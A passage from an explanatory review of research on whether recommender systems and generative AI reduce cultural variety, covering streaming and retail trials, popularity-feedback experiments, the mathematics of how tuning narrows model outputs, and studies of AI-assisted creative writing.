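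Different comparison groups probably explain much of the disagreement about whether recommendations increase concentration. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, a collaborative filter produced a Gini coefficient of 0.81, compared with 0.72 for no recommendations and 0.85 for a best-seller list. The same system therefore increased concentration relative to no recommendations but reduced it relative to the list. Lee and Hosanagar compared their systems with an empty space on the page, while Holtz and colleagues compared theirs with a popularity list.

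Holtz and colleagues also point to differences in the algorithms, settings and measures. The measures can't explain everything, since the Gini coefficient moved in opposite directions in the two trials. The algorithms may matter more, because a system based on sales is biased towards what sells, while one based on musical taste is more likely to treat a jazz listener and a metal listener differently.

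The podcast trial could not test the feedback loop, because Spotify fixed the suggestions beforehand. The retailer's system retrained on new behaviour, but only for two weeks. Neither trial shows what years of retraining would do to variety.

### Evidence from everyday listening

In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) studied listening outside a trial, using about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users in July 2019. They placed songs in an embedding built from 850 million playlists, so that songs often put on the same playlist lay close together. A listener's score was the average similarity between the songs they played and the centre of their listening, so a higher score meant narrower tastes. Somebody who alternates between two Beatles songs therefore scores higher than somebody who alternates between a funk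 song and a Gregorian chant, though both play two songs equally often.

Anderson and colleagues compared songs that users sought out, for example by searching, with songs that came from personalised playlists, curated playlists or automatic radio stations. The songs users sought out were typically much more diverse. Users whose listening broadened over time also tended to move away from algorithmic listening.

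This does not establish that the algorithms narrowed anyone's taste. A radio station that starts from one song will play similar songs, and people may choose it because they want to hear them. Listeners who are becoming more curious may start searching for music themselves, whatever the recommender does. The podcast trial is better evidence of cause, but it studied people's first podcasts, not their established musical habits.

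Among equally active Spotify users, those with the broadest tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave the service. If broad listening makes people stay, and isn't just a habit of loyal customers, then recommendations that increase listening in the short term but narrow its range could lose Spotify subscribers later.

Editors and radio stations also guide what people hear. *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of online music listening, found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations could push variety in opposite directions, depending on the type of listener. French radio stations were more repetitive than streaming users, but often played more songs by less popular artists. A listener who switches from radio to streaming may therefore hear less repetition but also fewer songs by less popular artists.

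Researchers have not settled how recommendations and popularity rankings affect variety. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reports that findings on consumption diversity often conflict. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) list the effect of algorithmic curation on cultural diversity as an open research question in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*.

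### Popularity counts and new work

In all of these studies, people chose from works that already existed. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues note in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production* that researchers have paid far less attention to recommenders' effects on production than to their effects on consumption. If musicians copy whatever is at the top of the chart, a ranking could narrow the range of music that gets made as well as the range people listen to.

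Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, used drawings to test the effect of popularity counts. Their 1,008 participants edited black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels in 128 separate chains. Each chain ran for 60 generations. In each generation, one person saw up to twelve of the chain's latest images, chose one, changed between 1 and 24 of its pixels and added the result to the chain. In half of the chains, participants also saw how many times others had already chosen each image. Each of these chains was paired with one that started from the same image but showed no counts.

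Gautheron and colleagues asked everyone to make images that later participants would choose. Building on a popular image meant starting from something people liked, but also competing with many similar images, so participants could reasonably have responded to the counts by trying to stand out.

On average, the images on offer were less diverse in the chains with counts, by each of three measures: how distantly related the images were by descent, how many pixels differed, and how far apart they were in an embedding that reflects what an image depicts. Chains with counts also moved away from their earlier images more slowly. Success was more unequal in these chains, with a Gini coefficient of 0.69 against 0.61 in the chains without counts.

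Part of the change came from how people chose. Gautheron and colleagues fitted a statistical model to estimate how often participants chose images for their qualities, followed popularity, avoided popularity or picked at random. Following popularity was common when participants saw popularity counts and nearly absent when they didn't. It mostly replaced random picks, while participants chose images for their qualities about as often with counts as without. Random picks may be valuable to a culture because they give unpopular lines of work a chance to continue.

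Participants who saw counts also altered fewer pixels. Their odds of turning an image into something fundamentally different were 16 per cent lower, and their odds of extending a pattern already in the image were 18 per cent higher. Gautheron and colleagues compare this to runaway selection in animals, in which a preference for an ornament and the ornament itself drive each other to extremes. These effects are modest, and the counts may not have directly made people more cautious, because participants who saw them started from different images, which may have led to smaller changes. Gautheron and colleagues say further experiments should separate the two explanations.

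Another 486 people rated the images. Over the first 48 generations, they gave images from the chains with counts lower scores for aesthetics and creativity. In the last twelve, the gap shrank and may have reversed, but the evidence for that is weak (p = 0.14, so if there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in seven).

Gautheron and colleagues offer a possible explanation with a simple model of improvement by trial and error. Bold editing improves poor images quickly because most changes help. Once images are good, most changes make them worse, so cautious editing protects earlier gains. If that is right, popularity counts would slow a new art form's improvement at first and later help it keep its best work, while reducing variety throughout.

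No AI made, edited or ranked these images, so the narrowing came from people who could see what had succeeded. The experiment is less useful for estimating the size of the effect in real culture, because the drawings were tiny and no chain could borrow from another. Real artists borrow across scenes and countries, which, as Gautheron and colleagues point out, might weaken or amplify the effect.

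## Why are a model's outputs less varied than the work it learned from?

A generative model can lose variety at four stages: when developers choose its training data, when they train it to predict that data, when they tune it towards answers people like, and when software picks the words of each reply. Most of the measured loss appears during tuning, although the other stages contribute. A made-up archive with equal numbers of tragedies and comedies shows how small losses add up.

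### Approval in the training data

Developers rarely train on everything they can collect. For its 2019 language model GPT-2, OpenAI wanted web pages that somebody had found worth reading. It gathered about 8 million documents by following links in Reddit posts that had a score of at least three from other users. LAION, a non-profit that compiles image collections, trained a small program on people's ratings of pictures and used it to predict how attractive other images were, on a scale of one to ten. About 600 million of its roughly 2.3 billion images with English captions scored five or more. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained partly on images selected by this score.

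A filter like this changes the mixture whenever it approves some kinds of work more often than others. If an archive holds equal numbers of tragedies and comedies, and 30 per cent of the tragedies pass but only 20 per cent of the comedies, the training data will be 60 per cent tragedy and 40 per cent comedy, although nobody set out to remove comedies.

Availability also skews the data toward recent work. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) cites a count of the books in LibGen, a pirate library from which both Anthropic and Meta took training data. LibGen held about 66,000 works of fiction published before 2000 and 680,000 published since.

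It is hard to say how much variety is lost when training data is filtered. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained otherwise identical models with and without filters for quality and toxicity, but they compared the models' performance and toxicity, not the variety of their outputs. Most studies of variety start with the base model, the pretrained model before any tuning. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, point out that this probably understates the total loss, since the data had already been filtered.

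### Pretraining and the original mixture

In principle, pretraining preserves whatever mixture the data contain. The training software penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the author actually wrote. Suppose the model gives tragedy a probability of q. Its average penalty on the filtered archive is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

which is smallest when 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), or q = 0.6. A model that predicted nothing but tragedies would suffer an unlimited penalty at the first comedy. Real models fall short of this ideal, especially for rare kinds of work that they have seen only a few times.

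Even a model that perfectly copies the overall mixture of its training work can give narrow answers to a particular request, because it continues the text it is given. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked three base models to complete metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope, a hundred times each. Given a bare opening, Llama 3.1 compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. With "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same opening, 87 per cent of its answers compared time to a river. The other two models compared it to a thief, in 85 and 76 per cent of answers.

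Fortier and colleagues conclude that models learn to converge during pretraining and that tuning only brings this out. But the rubber band and worm metaphors came from the same untuned model, so unusual metaphors survived pretraining along with the usual ones. The cheerful phrase probably made the model continue as a helpful assistant would, with a conventional answer. In the team's preliminary analysis, how often a comparison appears in the training data didn't fully explain which one dominates.

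### How tuning magnifies a small preference

Developers who tune a model with a reward model want higher scores, but they also want the model to keep the language and knowledge it gained in pretraining. A standard method therefore maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π₀(x))

Here π₀(x) is the probability that the base model produces output x, π(x) is the probability after tuning, r(x) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to one. Setting the derivative for each output to a common constant gives r(x) − β ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) = constant, and therefore

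π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Tuning multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The change in the odds between two types of story therefore depends only on the gap between their rewards. Suppose tragedies score 0.2 more than comedies and β is 0.1. The odds of a tragedy start at 60 to 40, or 1.5, and tuning multiplies them by exp(0.2/0.1) = 7.4. The new odds are 11.1, or about 92 to 8. The effective number of story types falls from 1.96 to 1.33.

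A gap of 0.2 is small. In the usual kind of reward model, it means that raters choose the tragedy 55 per cent of the time. The same gap has very different effects under different penalties:

| β | Tragedies after tuning | Comedies after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 1% |

If the two types scored equally, the split would stay at 60 to 40 whatever the value of β, so a preference for good work over bad need not reduce variety among good works. Variety falls in the example because the reward model reduces a divided public to a single ranking. Although 45 per cent of choices favour comedies, the tuned model writes a comedy one time in twelve. The formula gives the result of perfect training. Actual training stops earlier and often uses several kinds of reward, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism and don't predict any particular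 model's output.

Reward models can also give different scores to answers that people like equally. For *Artificial Hivemind*, the study that collected metaphors for time, Jiang and colleagues gathered 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models' scores matched people's ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good or disagreed about which was better. Tuning a model on these scores can therefore eliminate an answer that people liked just as much as the one it favours.

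### Typicality bias

Some of the gap may come from typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer text that resembles a lot of existing writing and that a base model therefore assigns high probability. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined several thousand pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and found that raters tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful.

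Suppose that a rater's score is the true quality of an output plus a bonus, α ln π₀(x), for familiarity. Putting this into the tuning formula gives

π(x) ∝ π₀(x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality(x)/β)

The base model's probabilities are now raised to a power greater than one, which makes common outputs more common and rare ones rarer. If α and β are both 0.1, the power is 2, and a mix of 60 per cent tragedies and 40 per cent comedies of identical quality becomes 69 per cent tragedies and 31 per cent comedies.

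Raters' experience probably affects the size of the bonus. Chakrabarty and Dhillon showed pairs of short literary passages, one human and one AI-written, to writers from leading graduate programmes and to members of the public. The writers discussed voice, imagery and syntax, while the public mostly cared about flow and clarity. When the models had only been given examples of the style to imitate, the writers preferred the human passage in 82.7 per cent of cases. The public consistently preferred the AI passage. A developer who hired only members of the public as raters would therefore tune the model towards prose that the writers found worse.

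### What happens at each stage of tuning

Researchers who compared models before 2025, including Kirk and colleagues, mostly blamed the reward stage of training for the loss of variety, because models tuned with rewards gave less varied answers than models that had only learned to follow instructions. Work on newer models suggests that much of the narrowing happens earlier in training.

Fortier and colleagues measured how similar answers were in the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models, whose developers publish a copy from each training stage. Tuning starts with example requests and answers, which teach the model to respond like an assistant. By the end of that stage, for most of 100 open-ended requests, a model's answers to the same request already had an average cosine similarity above 0.7. The later stages, which used preferences and rewards for correct answers, raised that similarity only modestly.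 Largely the same requests drew the most uniform answers at each stage.

To see what the example answers contribute, the team tuned a small Llama base model on about a thousand of them. Although only thirty were metaphors, and none of those covered the five test topics, the tuned model came to use one comparison more than any other for four of the topics. Adding one example of the model's most common comparison raised that comparison's share to between 48 and 92 per cent, depending on the topic. When the added example used the sixth most common comparison instead, that comparison's share was only 1 to 12 per cent. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model began using an implausible metaphor only after five to seven copies were added.

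So a small set of varied examples may not add much variety. The experiment used one small model and far fewer examples than commercial developers do, and the researchers did not test a broad change in the examples. Still, its results limit how much of the narrowing the reward formula can explain. The example answers also reflect approval, since developers choose them to show what a good reply looks like, but no reward model compares answers at this stage.

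Narrowing affects the content of answers as well as their style. Peter and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of eight model families. They asked for climate solutions in 64 wordings, fifty times each, and sorted the solutions mentioned into 48 topics. Renewable energy appeared far more often after tuning, while political and social change and alternative economic systems appeared less often. Nuclear power also appeared less often in the tuned open models but was common in the newest commercial ones, so models do not all narrow in the same direction.

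Peter and colleagues say that large tuned models were almost 50 times more likely to mention renewable energy, but that figure is an odds ratio. If a base model mentioned it in 10 per cent of answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that to 83 per cent, about eight times as often. Many of the prompts also asked for the "best" or "most promising" solution in one sentence, and a model that follows such an instruction should give a narrower answer than one that rambles. The result was similar for poverty and homelessness. The average distance between the solutions fell from 0.71 to 0.59, with universal basic income mentioned more often and landlord reform less often.

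### Temperature and other sampling settings

A trained model gives a probability for each possible next word, and software then chooses a word using those probabilities. The main setting for this choice is temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent for two words become 69 and 31 per cent, the same as in the example of typicality bias. As T approaches zero, the probability of picking the likelier word approaches 100 per cent.

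Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable words until their combined probability reaches a set share, such as 90 per cent, and discards the rest. At that setting, a choice between two words with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent is unaffected, because both are needed to reach the threshold. If tuning has already moved the probabilities to 92 and 8 per cent, the first word reaches the threshold alone, and the second never appears instead of appearing 8 per cent of the time.

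Most of the experiments in this section used a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, so low temperature did not cause the uniformity in their results. Raising the temperature helps only a little. At T = 2, the 92 to 8 split would only recover to 77 to 23, and every badly chosen word would also become more likely. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found that changing the temperature did little to make stories more varied.

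### Models compared with people

Showing that models' outputs are less varied than human work requires comparing the two on the same task. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) named the problem in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, an early study that compared models' book reviews and computer programs with the kind of human work the models had trained on. The models wrote positive reviews even of books that had divided readers. In programming, the narrowing was sometimes welcome, because the models wrote efficient solutions more often than people did.

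A single model's answers to the same request tend to be very similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, the average similarity between fifty such answers exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers was between 0.71 and 0.82, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. The study had no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for three requests but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

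Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, found a way around this with a collection of answers that volunteers had written for an earlier project. They put 390 of its requests, in 13 languages, to 23 models, fifty times each. These were the average similarities between answers to the same request:

| Answers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model, asked again | 0.857 |
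| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people. The gap there is 0.093, less than half the gap for a single model asked repeatedly. Davey and colleagues defend the larger figure, arguing that most people hear from many others but consult the same model. Which figure matters depends on how many models a society uses.

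Models' answers were also about four times as long as people's. The researchers cut every answer to 500 characters to check that length did not explain the repetition within a model, but they did not repeat that check across different models. Each request had only about three human answers, and some of the difference between people may reflect how much effort the volunteers put in. In Basque, unlike the other languages, people's answers were more alike than those of different models.

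Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, used creativity tests so that differences in prose style would matter less. People and models listed unusual uses for five objects, such as a fork and a pair of trousers, named ten words as unrelated to each other as possible, and wrote chains of up to twenty words from a starting word. Wenger and Kenett tested 22 models but used only seven for the main statistics, one from each developer, because models from the same family might give similar answers. They recruited 114 participants online and removed 12 that seemed to be bots.

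The journal article *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026) reports that models individually matched or outscored the 102 people who remained in the study, but gave answers much more alike than the people's. Telling the models to be more creative increased their variety slightly, but people still varied more. The sample of seven models was small, though each came from a different company. To guard against hidden AI use, Wenger and Kenett also used tests that people had taken in person before AI was widespread.

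Longer texts, such as stories, show the same pattern. In *Echoes in AI* (2025), Xu, Jojic and colleagues had models continue the same story many times and counted how often plot elements recurred. Models often repeated their own plot elements, while those in stories by people rarely reappeared. D K and Hatzel object that this method looks at short segments, so they compared whole stories. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur writers, along with popular human stories of 200 to 300 words, and had ten models write stories from the same prompts. Readers or software then picked which of two stories had a narrative more similar to that of a third.

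When the first story came from a model, the software chose a human story over a model's only 9 to 17 per cent of the time. Most of the larger models' stories won 80 to 90 per cent of comparisons with another story by the same model, compared with 31 per cent for two stories by different people. The software agreed with human readers in 82 per cent of a hundred test cases, nearly as often as the readers agreed with each other. The human stories were more varied even though they had also been selected for approval, each having at least 100 upvotes.

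Researchers disagree about whether models are growing more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) reports that answers to open-ended prompts have become more similar across models released since 2023. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) applied 25 measures to 15 models from five families, released between 2024 and 2026. On most measures, each model's own answers had become more alike. The embedding distance between models fell by 10 per cent, but models moved further apart on many other measures. They increasingly organised their answers in the same way while differing more in vocabulary and in how they addressed the user. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from the heavy use of embeddings to measure similarity.

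Wenger told Duke University that she expected models to converge because they are trained on the same internet data and toward the same goal. Both explanations fit the evidence, but nobody outside the companies can separate their effects because developers disclose too little about their data and tuning.

### A loop between images and captions

Outputs can also become less varied when models repeatedly work from each other's work, even without further training. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2026) paired an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, with LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. The generator made an image from a sentence, LLaVA captioned it, and the generator made a new image from the caption. They repeated this for 100 rounds. The team ran 700 of these chains from varied starting sentences,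 at seven temperature settings. The chains ended in only 12 kinds of image, including stormy lighthouses, cities at night and rustic buildings, which the team calls "visual elevator music". Other combinations of models behaved similarly.

When one model captions an image and another generates a new image from the caption, each caption leaves out most of the image, and the generator fills the gaps with whatever is typical. After enough rounds, little of the starting sentence remains, and the pictures reflect the two models' tendencies. The pictures can therefore lose variety even when nobody retrains the models. This matters most in automated systems that pass work from one model to another without a person checking it.

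The loop is a poor guide to culture as a whole because it lacks the choices people normally make when they use image generators. They start from their own idea, reject images they dislike and stop after a few attempts. People also drift towards the conventional when they pass a message along. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed in 1932 that a story retold from person to person lost its unfamiliar details. The experiment didn't have people do the same task with pictures and captions, so it can't show whether models drift faster or further than we do.

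### Can models only average the past?

A pretrained model that has learned a mixture of 60 per cent tragedies and 40 per cent comedies writes some of each, rather than only stories that blend the two. The claim critics sometimes make, that a generative model can only produce an average of the work it learned from, is therefore wrong about pretraining if taken literally.

Tuned models do tend towards the middle, though. If stories were points scattered around a centre, a story at the centre would usually be closer to any given story than a randomly chosen one would be. D K and Hatzel found this pattern when readers compared a person's story with another person's and a model's. The readers judged the model's story to be closer in 8 of 11 cases. Software comparisons showed the same tendency for the strongest commercial models. D K and Hatzel describe these models as converging on a generic average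 narrative that resembles many human stories but doesn't match their range.

Individual outputs can still be well above average. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026), a review of research up to June 2026, found that models outscored the average person in most independent comparisons of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. The best human performers still did better than the models, and some of the models' advantage came from giving more answers. These tests usually reward ideas that are far from the prompt, without checking whether they are new to the world. The results can therefore refute the claim that models are mediocre, but not the claim that they recombine what exists.

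Chakrabarty and Dhillon's second experiment is better evidence that models write close to the average by default but aren't limited to it. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, and tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. The 28 trained writers, who had preferred human passages by a wide margin, now preferred the AI's in 62 per cent of cases. The human passages were also imitations of these authors, written by members of the same group.

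Better prose of this kind does not necessarily bring more variety. Each copy learned one voice, so it probably became narrower than the general model, and any gain in variety would come from having many copies. If readers and publishers mostly asked for the same few famous authors, thirty voices might add little variety to what people read. The experiment also tested style much more than ideas, because both the models and the writers received a detailed description of what should happen in each passage. To measure variety, researchers would need to have one of these copies write many passages without such a description and compare their range with that of the author's own work.

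## Does creating with AI make different people's work more alike?

A narrow model doesn't necessarily make its users' work narrow. A writer who asks for ten plots can reject nine and rework the tenth, and two writers who receive the same plot can take it in different directions. Researchers test the effect by having some people do a task with AI and others do it without, then comparing how much the work varies within each group. In most of these experiments, raters preferred the work made with AI, but it was slightly more alike. The size of the effect depends on what the AI contributes and when, and one large experiment found that work made with AI was more varied.

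### Eight-sentence stories

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story, suitable for teenagers and young adults, about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Ninety-five wrote alone, 100 could request one story idea from GPT-4, and 98 could request up to five. Each idea was a three-sentence summary generated on request. Writers could not paste an idea into their story or change the prompt sent to GPT-4. About 88 per cent of those who could request an idea did so.

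Another 600 people each rated six stories without knowing that some of the writers had had help. They scored novelty and also usefulness, which here meant that a story suited its audience and could become a published book. The table compares writers who had access to AI ideas with writers who worked alone:

| | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, all writers | +5.4% | +8.1% |
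| Usefulness, all writers | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Novelty, less creative writers | +6.3% | +10.7% |
| Usefulness, less creative writers | +5.5% | +11.5% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (100-point scale) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

Before the task, everyone took a common creativity test by naming ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. People with low scores gained the most from AI ideas. When they had access to five ideas, readers found their stories up to 23 per cent more enjoyable and up to 27 per cent better written. High scorers gained almost nothing, although they requested ideas just as often. With access to five ideas, the two groups received about equal ratings.

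Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by comparing each story's embedding with the average embedding of all the other stories in its group. AI ideas raised a typical story's similarity score by 0.87 points when writers could get one idea and by 0.72 when they could get up to five, or about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among people who wrote alone. The difference between the two increases is well within the uncertainty of either figure, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether having more ideas to choose from changes the amount of convergence.

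Writers also stayed close to the ideas they had requested. Their stories were about 4 points more similar to the first idea they received than an unaided story was to a random AI idea on the same topic. This suggests that the stories converged because one model's ideas for a topic such as a sea adventure resemble each other, so even writers given different ideas started close together.

The effect is modest, and the task was very short. Doshi and Hauser point out that a three-sentence idea might guide a longer story much less. But writers who could converse with the model might rely on it more.

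### Better for each writer, worse for the collection

Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma, where each person does best by taking an action that harms the group if everyone takes it, such as overfishing. Writers who use AI get better ratings, so they have a reason to use it again. As more writers do the same, their stories become more alike.

Each rater read only six of the 293 stories, so the stories written with AI ideas could score higher for novelty even though they were more alike as a group. Someone who read hundreds of them might start to recognise the plots and rate them lower, and writers would then gain by doing something different. The dilemma therefore depends on audiences not noticing the repetition or not minding it.

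The experiment had only one round, and no writer saw the ratings before writing, so it could not show whether success with AI leads people to use it more. The pixel-drawing experiment by Gautheron and colleagues offers a hint. When participants saw which images were popular, they could have profited from standing out, but on average they produced less varied images.

In this dilemma, the most creative writers have little reason to use AI, since it did not improve their ratings. They requested ideas anyway, perhaps because they could not tell that the ideas weren't helping. Writers' ratings of their own stories were about the same in all three groups.

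### The average of 19 studies

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. Many of the studies measured similarity in more than one way, which gave 61 estimates of the effect. In their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), they report an average effect of d = 0.334 toward greater similarity. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive findings, did not explain the result.

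The statistic d measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. If each work is scored on how closely it resembles the others in its group, and the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then d = 0.334 means the curves overlap by about 87 per cent. If somebody picked one work made with AI and one made without at random, the AI work would score higher about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if AI made no difference, which is too small a gap to notice from reading two essays.

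The average difference between works hardly changes when a collection goes from a hundred kinds of work to fifty, so a small average shift can accompany a large loss of variety. The value of d measures only the shift relative to the spread of scores, so it can't show whether the number of kinds fell.

The effect on a whole culture also depends on how many people use AI. The experiments compare a group where everyone could use it with a group where nobody could. If half of all writers used it, both writers would be AI users in only about a quarter of pairs.

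Dolan (2026), *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, an article on De Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis, divides the studies into four groups: open-ended tests, such as listing uses for a paperclip; generating ideas for a specific problem, such as how to improve public transport; writing; and visual art. Convergence was strongest for specific problems, and De Rooij and Biskjaer found no strong evidence of differences among the other three groups. A specific problem has fewer sensible answers, so people may lean more on the model's suggestions, and those suggestions are more likely to coincide.

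Most of the evidence comes from text, and Dolan reports that the available studies did not adequately cover tools for composing music. An average dominated by language models is therefore weak evidence of whether songwriters who use AI converge, since AI might affect a song's melody, arrangement and sound differently from text. A few of the studies compared published essays and artworks from before and after AI came into wide use and also found a small loss of variety, but that evidence concerns whether published work has narrowed.

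### After people stop using AI

If people converge only while they use AI, variety should recover when they work without it. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 61 students at one university. On the first day, all the students did two creative tasks alone. For the next five days, 31 used ChatGPT with GPT-4 while the other 30 continued without it. On the seventh day, everyone worked alone again, and a month after the experiment they listed unusual uses for a sponge.

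The students with ChatGPT did better on nearly every measure of creativity while they had it, but most of that advantage disappeared on the seventh day. The similarity between their answers lasted longer. The two groups had started out with almost the same average similarity between students' answers, 0.35 and 0.36. A month later, it was 0.39 among the former ChatGPT users and 0.33 among the others.

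The result is worrying because the students seem to have lost the benefit of AI but kept its drawback. But the follow-up tested only 31 former users, all from the same university, on one short task. The loss of the benefit is also less clear than the title suggests. Liu and colleagues report no difference in novelty in the final test, but one of the paper's tables shows that the former ChatGPT users scored significantly higher.

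De Rooij and Biskjaer looked at the studies that gave people a new task after they had used AI, and found that some of the similarity carried over. They call this evidence preliminary because few studies tested for it. The experiments described here have gaps of a month at most, so we can't tell from them whether the effect fades after a year or builds up in people who use AI every day.

### An experiment in which AI ideas added variety

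Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, a study of 844 volunteers from 48 countries. Volunteers thought of a creative use for a tyre, a pair of trousers, a shoe, a table or a bottle. Before answering, they ranked a set of example ideas by creativity. In the control condition, all the examples came from people. In the other conditions, a few or many came from ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, and these were either labelled as AI-generated or left unlabelled.

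The human examples were the latest answers from earlier participants in the same condition, so each answer could influence the next few people. These chains restarted after every 20 answers. The experiment collected 3,414 answers across 175 chains.

Answers were more varied in the conditions with many AI examples than in the control condition. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which is 0 when neither set of values tends to be higher and 1 when every value in one set exceeds every value in the other. The delta was 0.31 when the AI examples were labeled and 0.26 when they weren't. With only a few AI examples, the difference was small or absent. The researchers found no difference in the quality of individual answers, which they measured with an automatic originality scorer that agrees closely with human judges on these five objects.

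Much of the result comes from the control condition, in which people saw only each other's ideas. Their answers grew more alike, with the average distance between them falling by 0.39 points per step of the chain on a 100-point scale. With many AI examples, the distance held steady or rose slightly. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's ideas interrupted the convergence because the model had produced them without seeing the group's ideas.

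Doshi and Hauser's control group, by contrast, wrote alone and had no shared ideas to converge on. AI ideas can therefore make work less varied than that of people working independently but more varied than that of people copying each other. Different comparison groups probably also explain why the retail and podcast trials of recommender systems had conflicting results.

Several other features of the design may have contributed:

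- Participants did not ask the AI for help. They saw its ideas among other people's, as one might on social media, and then had to offer an idea of their own.
- Listing unusual uses for an object is an open-ended task, and the meta-analysis found less convergence on such tasks than on specific problems.
- About two in five participants came from a newsletter for creative professionals. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the writers who scored highest for creativity were also the ones whose ratings AI ideas changed least.
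- Twenty answers may be too few for the AI's own habits to show. ChatGPT's ideas were new to each chain at first, but a group that drew on the same model for hundreds of rounds might eventually settle on its favourites.

The experiment also did not test fresh ideas from people outside the chain. Any outside source might have broken up the convergence, so the benefit may not be specific to AI. The result still matters because most people see far more AI-generated material than they ask for, and much of human culture is people responding to each other's work.

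### Which part of the work the AI does

If narrow starting ideas cause the convergence, it should matter whether AI supplies the idea or works on one a person already has. Doshi, Hauser and two co-authors describe four of their studies in *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. In one, modelled on the *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest, AI reduced variety when it generated captions. When people wrote the captions and AI only helped choose among them, variety was about the same as without AI.

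Another of the four studies compared ways for people and AI to write stories together. Stories were most alike when AI led the writing and people approved the result, and less alike when the two worked together throughout. When people came up with the ideas and AI drafted the text, the stories were nearly as varied as those written without AI.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested the stages of writing a short story one at a time. They divided the work into six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. Each step went to a different person or a separate copy of GPT-4 Turbo, working only from the writing prompt and the result of the previous step. The experiment involved 333 people and produced 427 story versions. Other people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 7. Diversity was one minus a story's average similarity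 to stories from other six-step chains with the same prompt.

All-human chains scored 4.35 for creativity and 0.53 for diversity, and all-AI chains scored 5.10 and 0.19. Li and colleagues then put a human in one role and left the rest to AI:

| Human's role | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewing, both times | 0.21 |
| Revising, both times | 0.40 |

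Reviewers had little influence because the AI revisers mostly ignored their advice. Human drafts were initially about as diverse as AI drafts based on human plans, but they lost more of that diversity when an AI revised them. AI revisers tended to keep the plot and change the wording, so plots planned by people usually survived. Human revisers more often removed events or changed their role in the story, and no AI smoothed out the text afterward.

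Li and colleagues recommend human planning because it increased diversity while preserving the AI's higher creativity ratings. The increase in diversity is large and clear, but the claim about creativity relies on finding no significant difference among groups of only 22 to 24 complete chains. Even the widest gap in ratings, from 4.54 with human revisers to 5.33 with human reviewers, was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

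The gap between 0.53 and 0.19 probably overstates the difference in useful variety. Some human diversity came from people who strayed from the task. One wrote about a young man asleep on a bench when the prompt called for a story about an AI becoming conscious, and the next person had to steer the story back. The AI also ran at a low temperature of 0.5 with a fixed random seed. Using a higher temperature with new seeds raised its diversity, as did giving each copy a different persona, but neither change brought it up to the human level.

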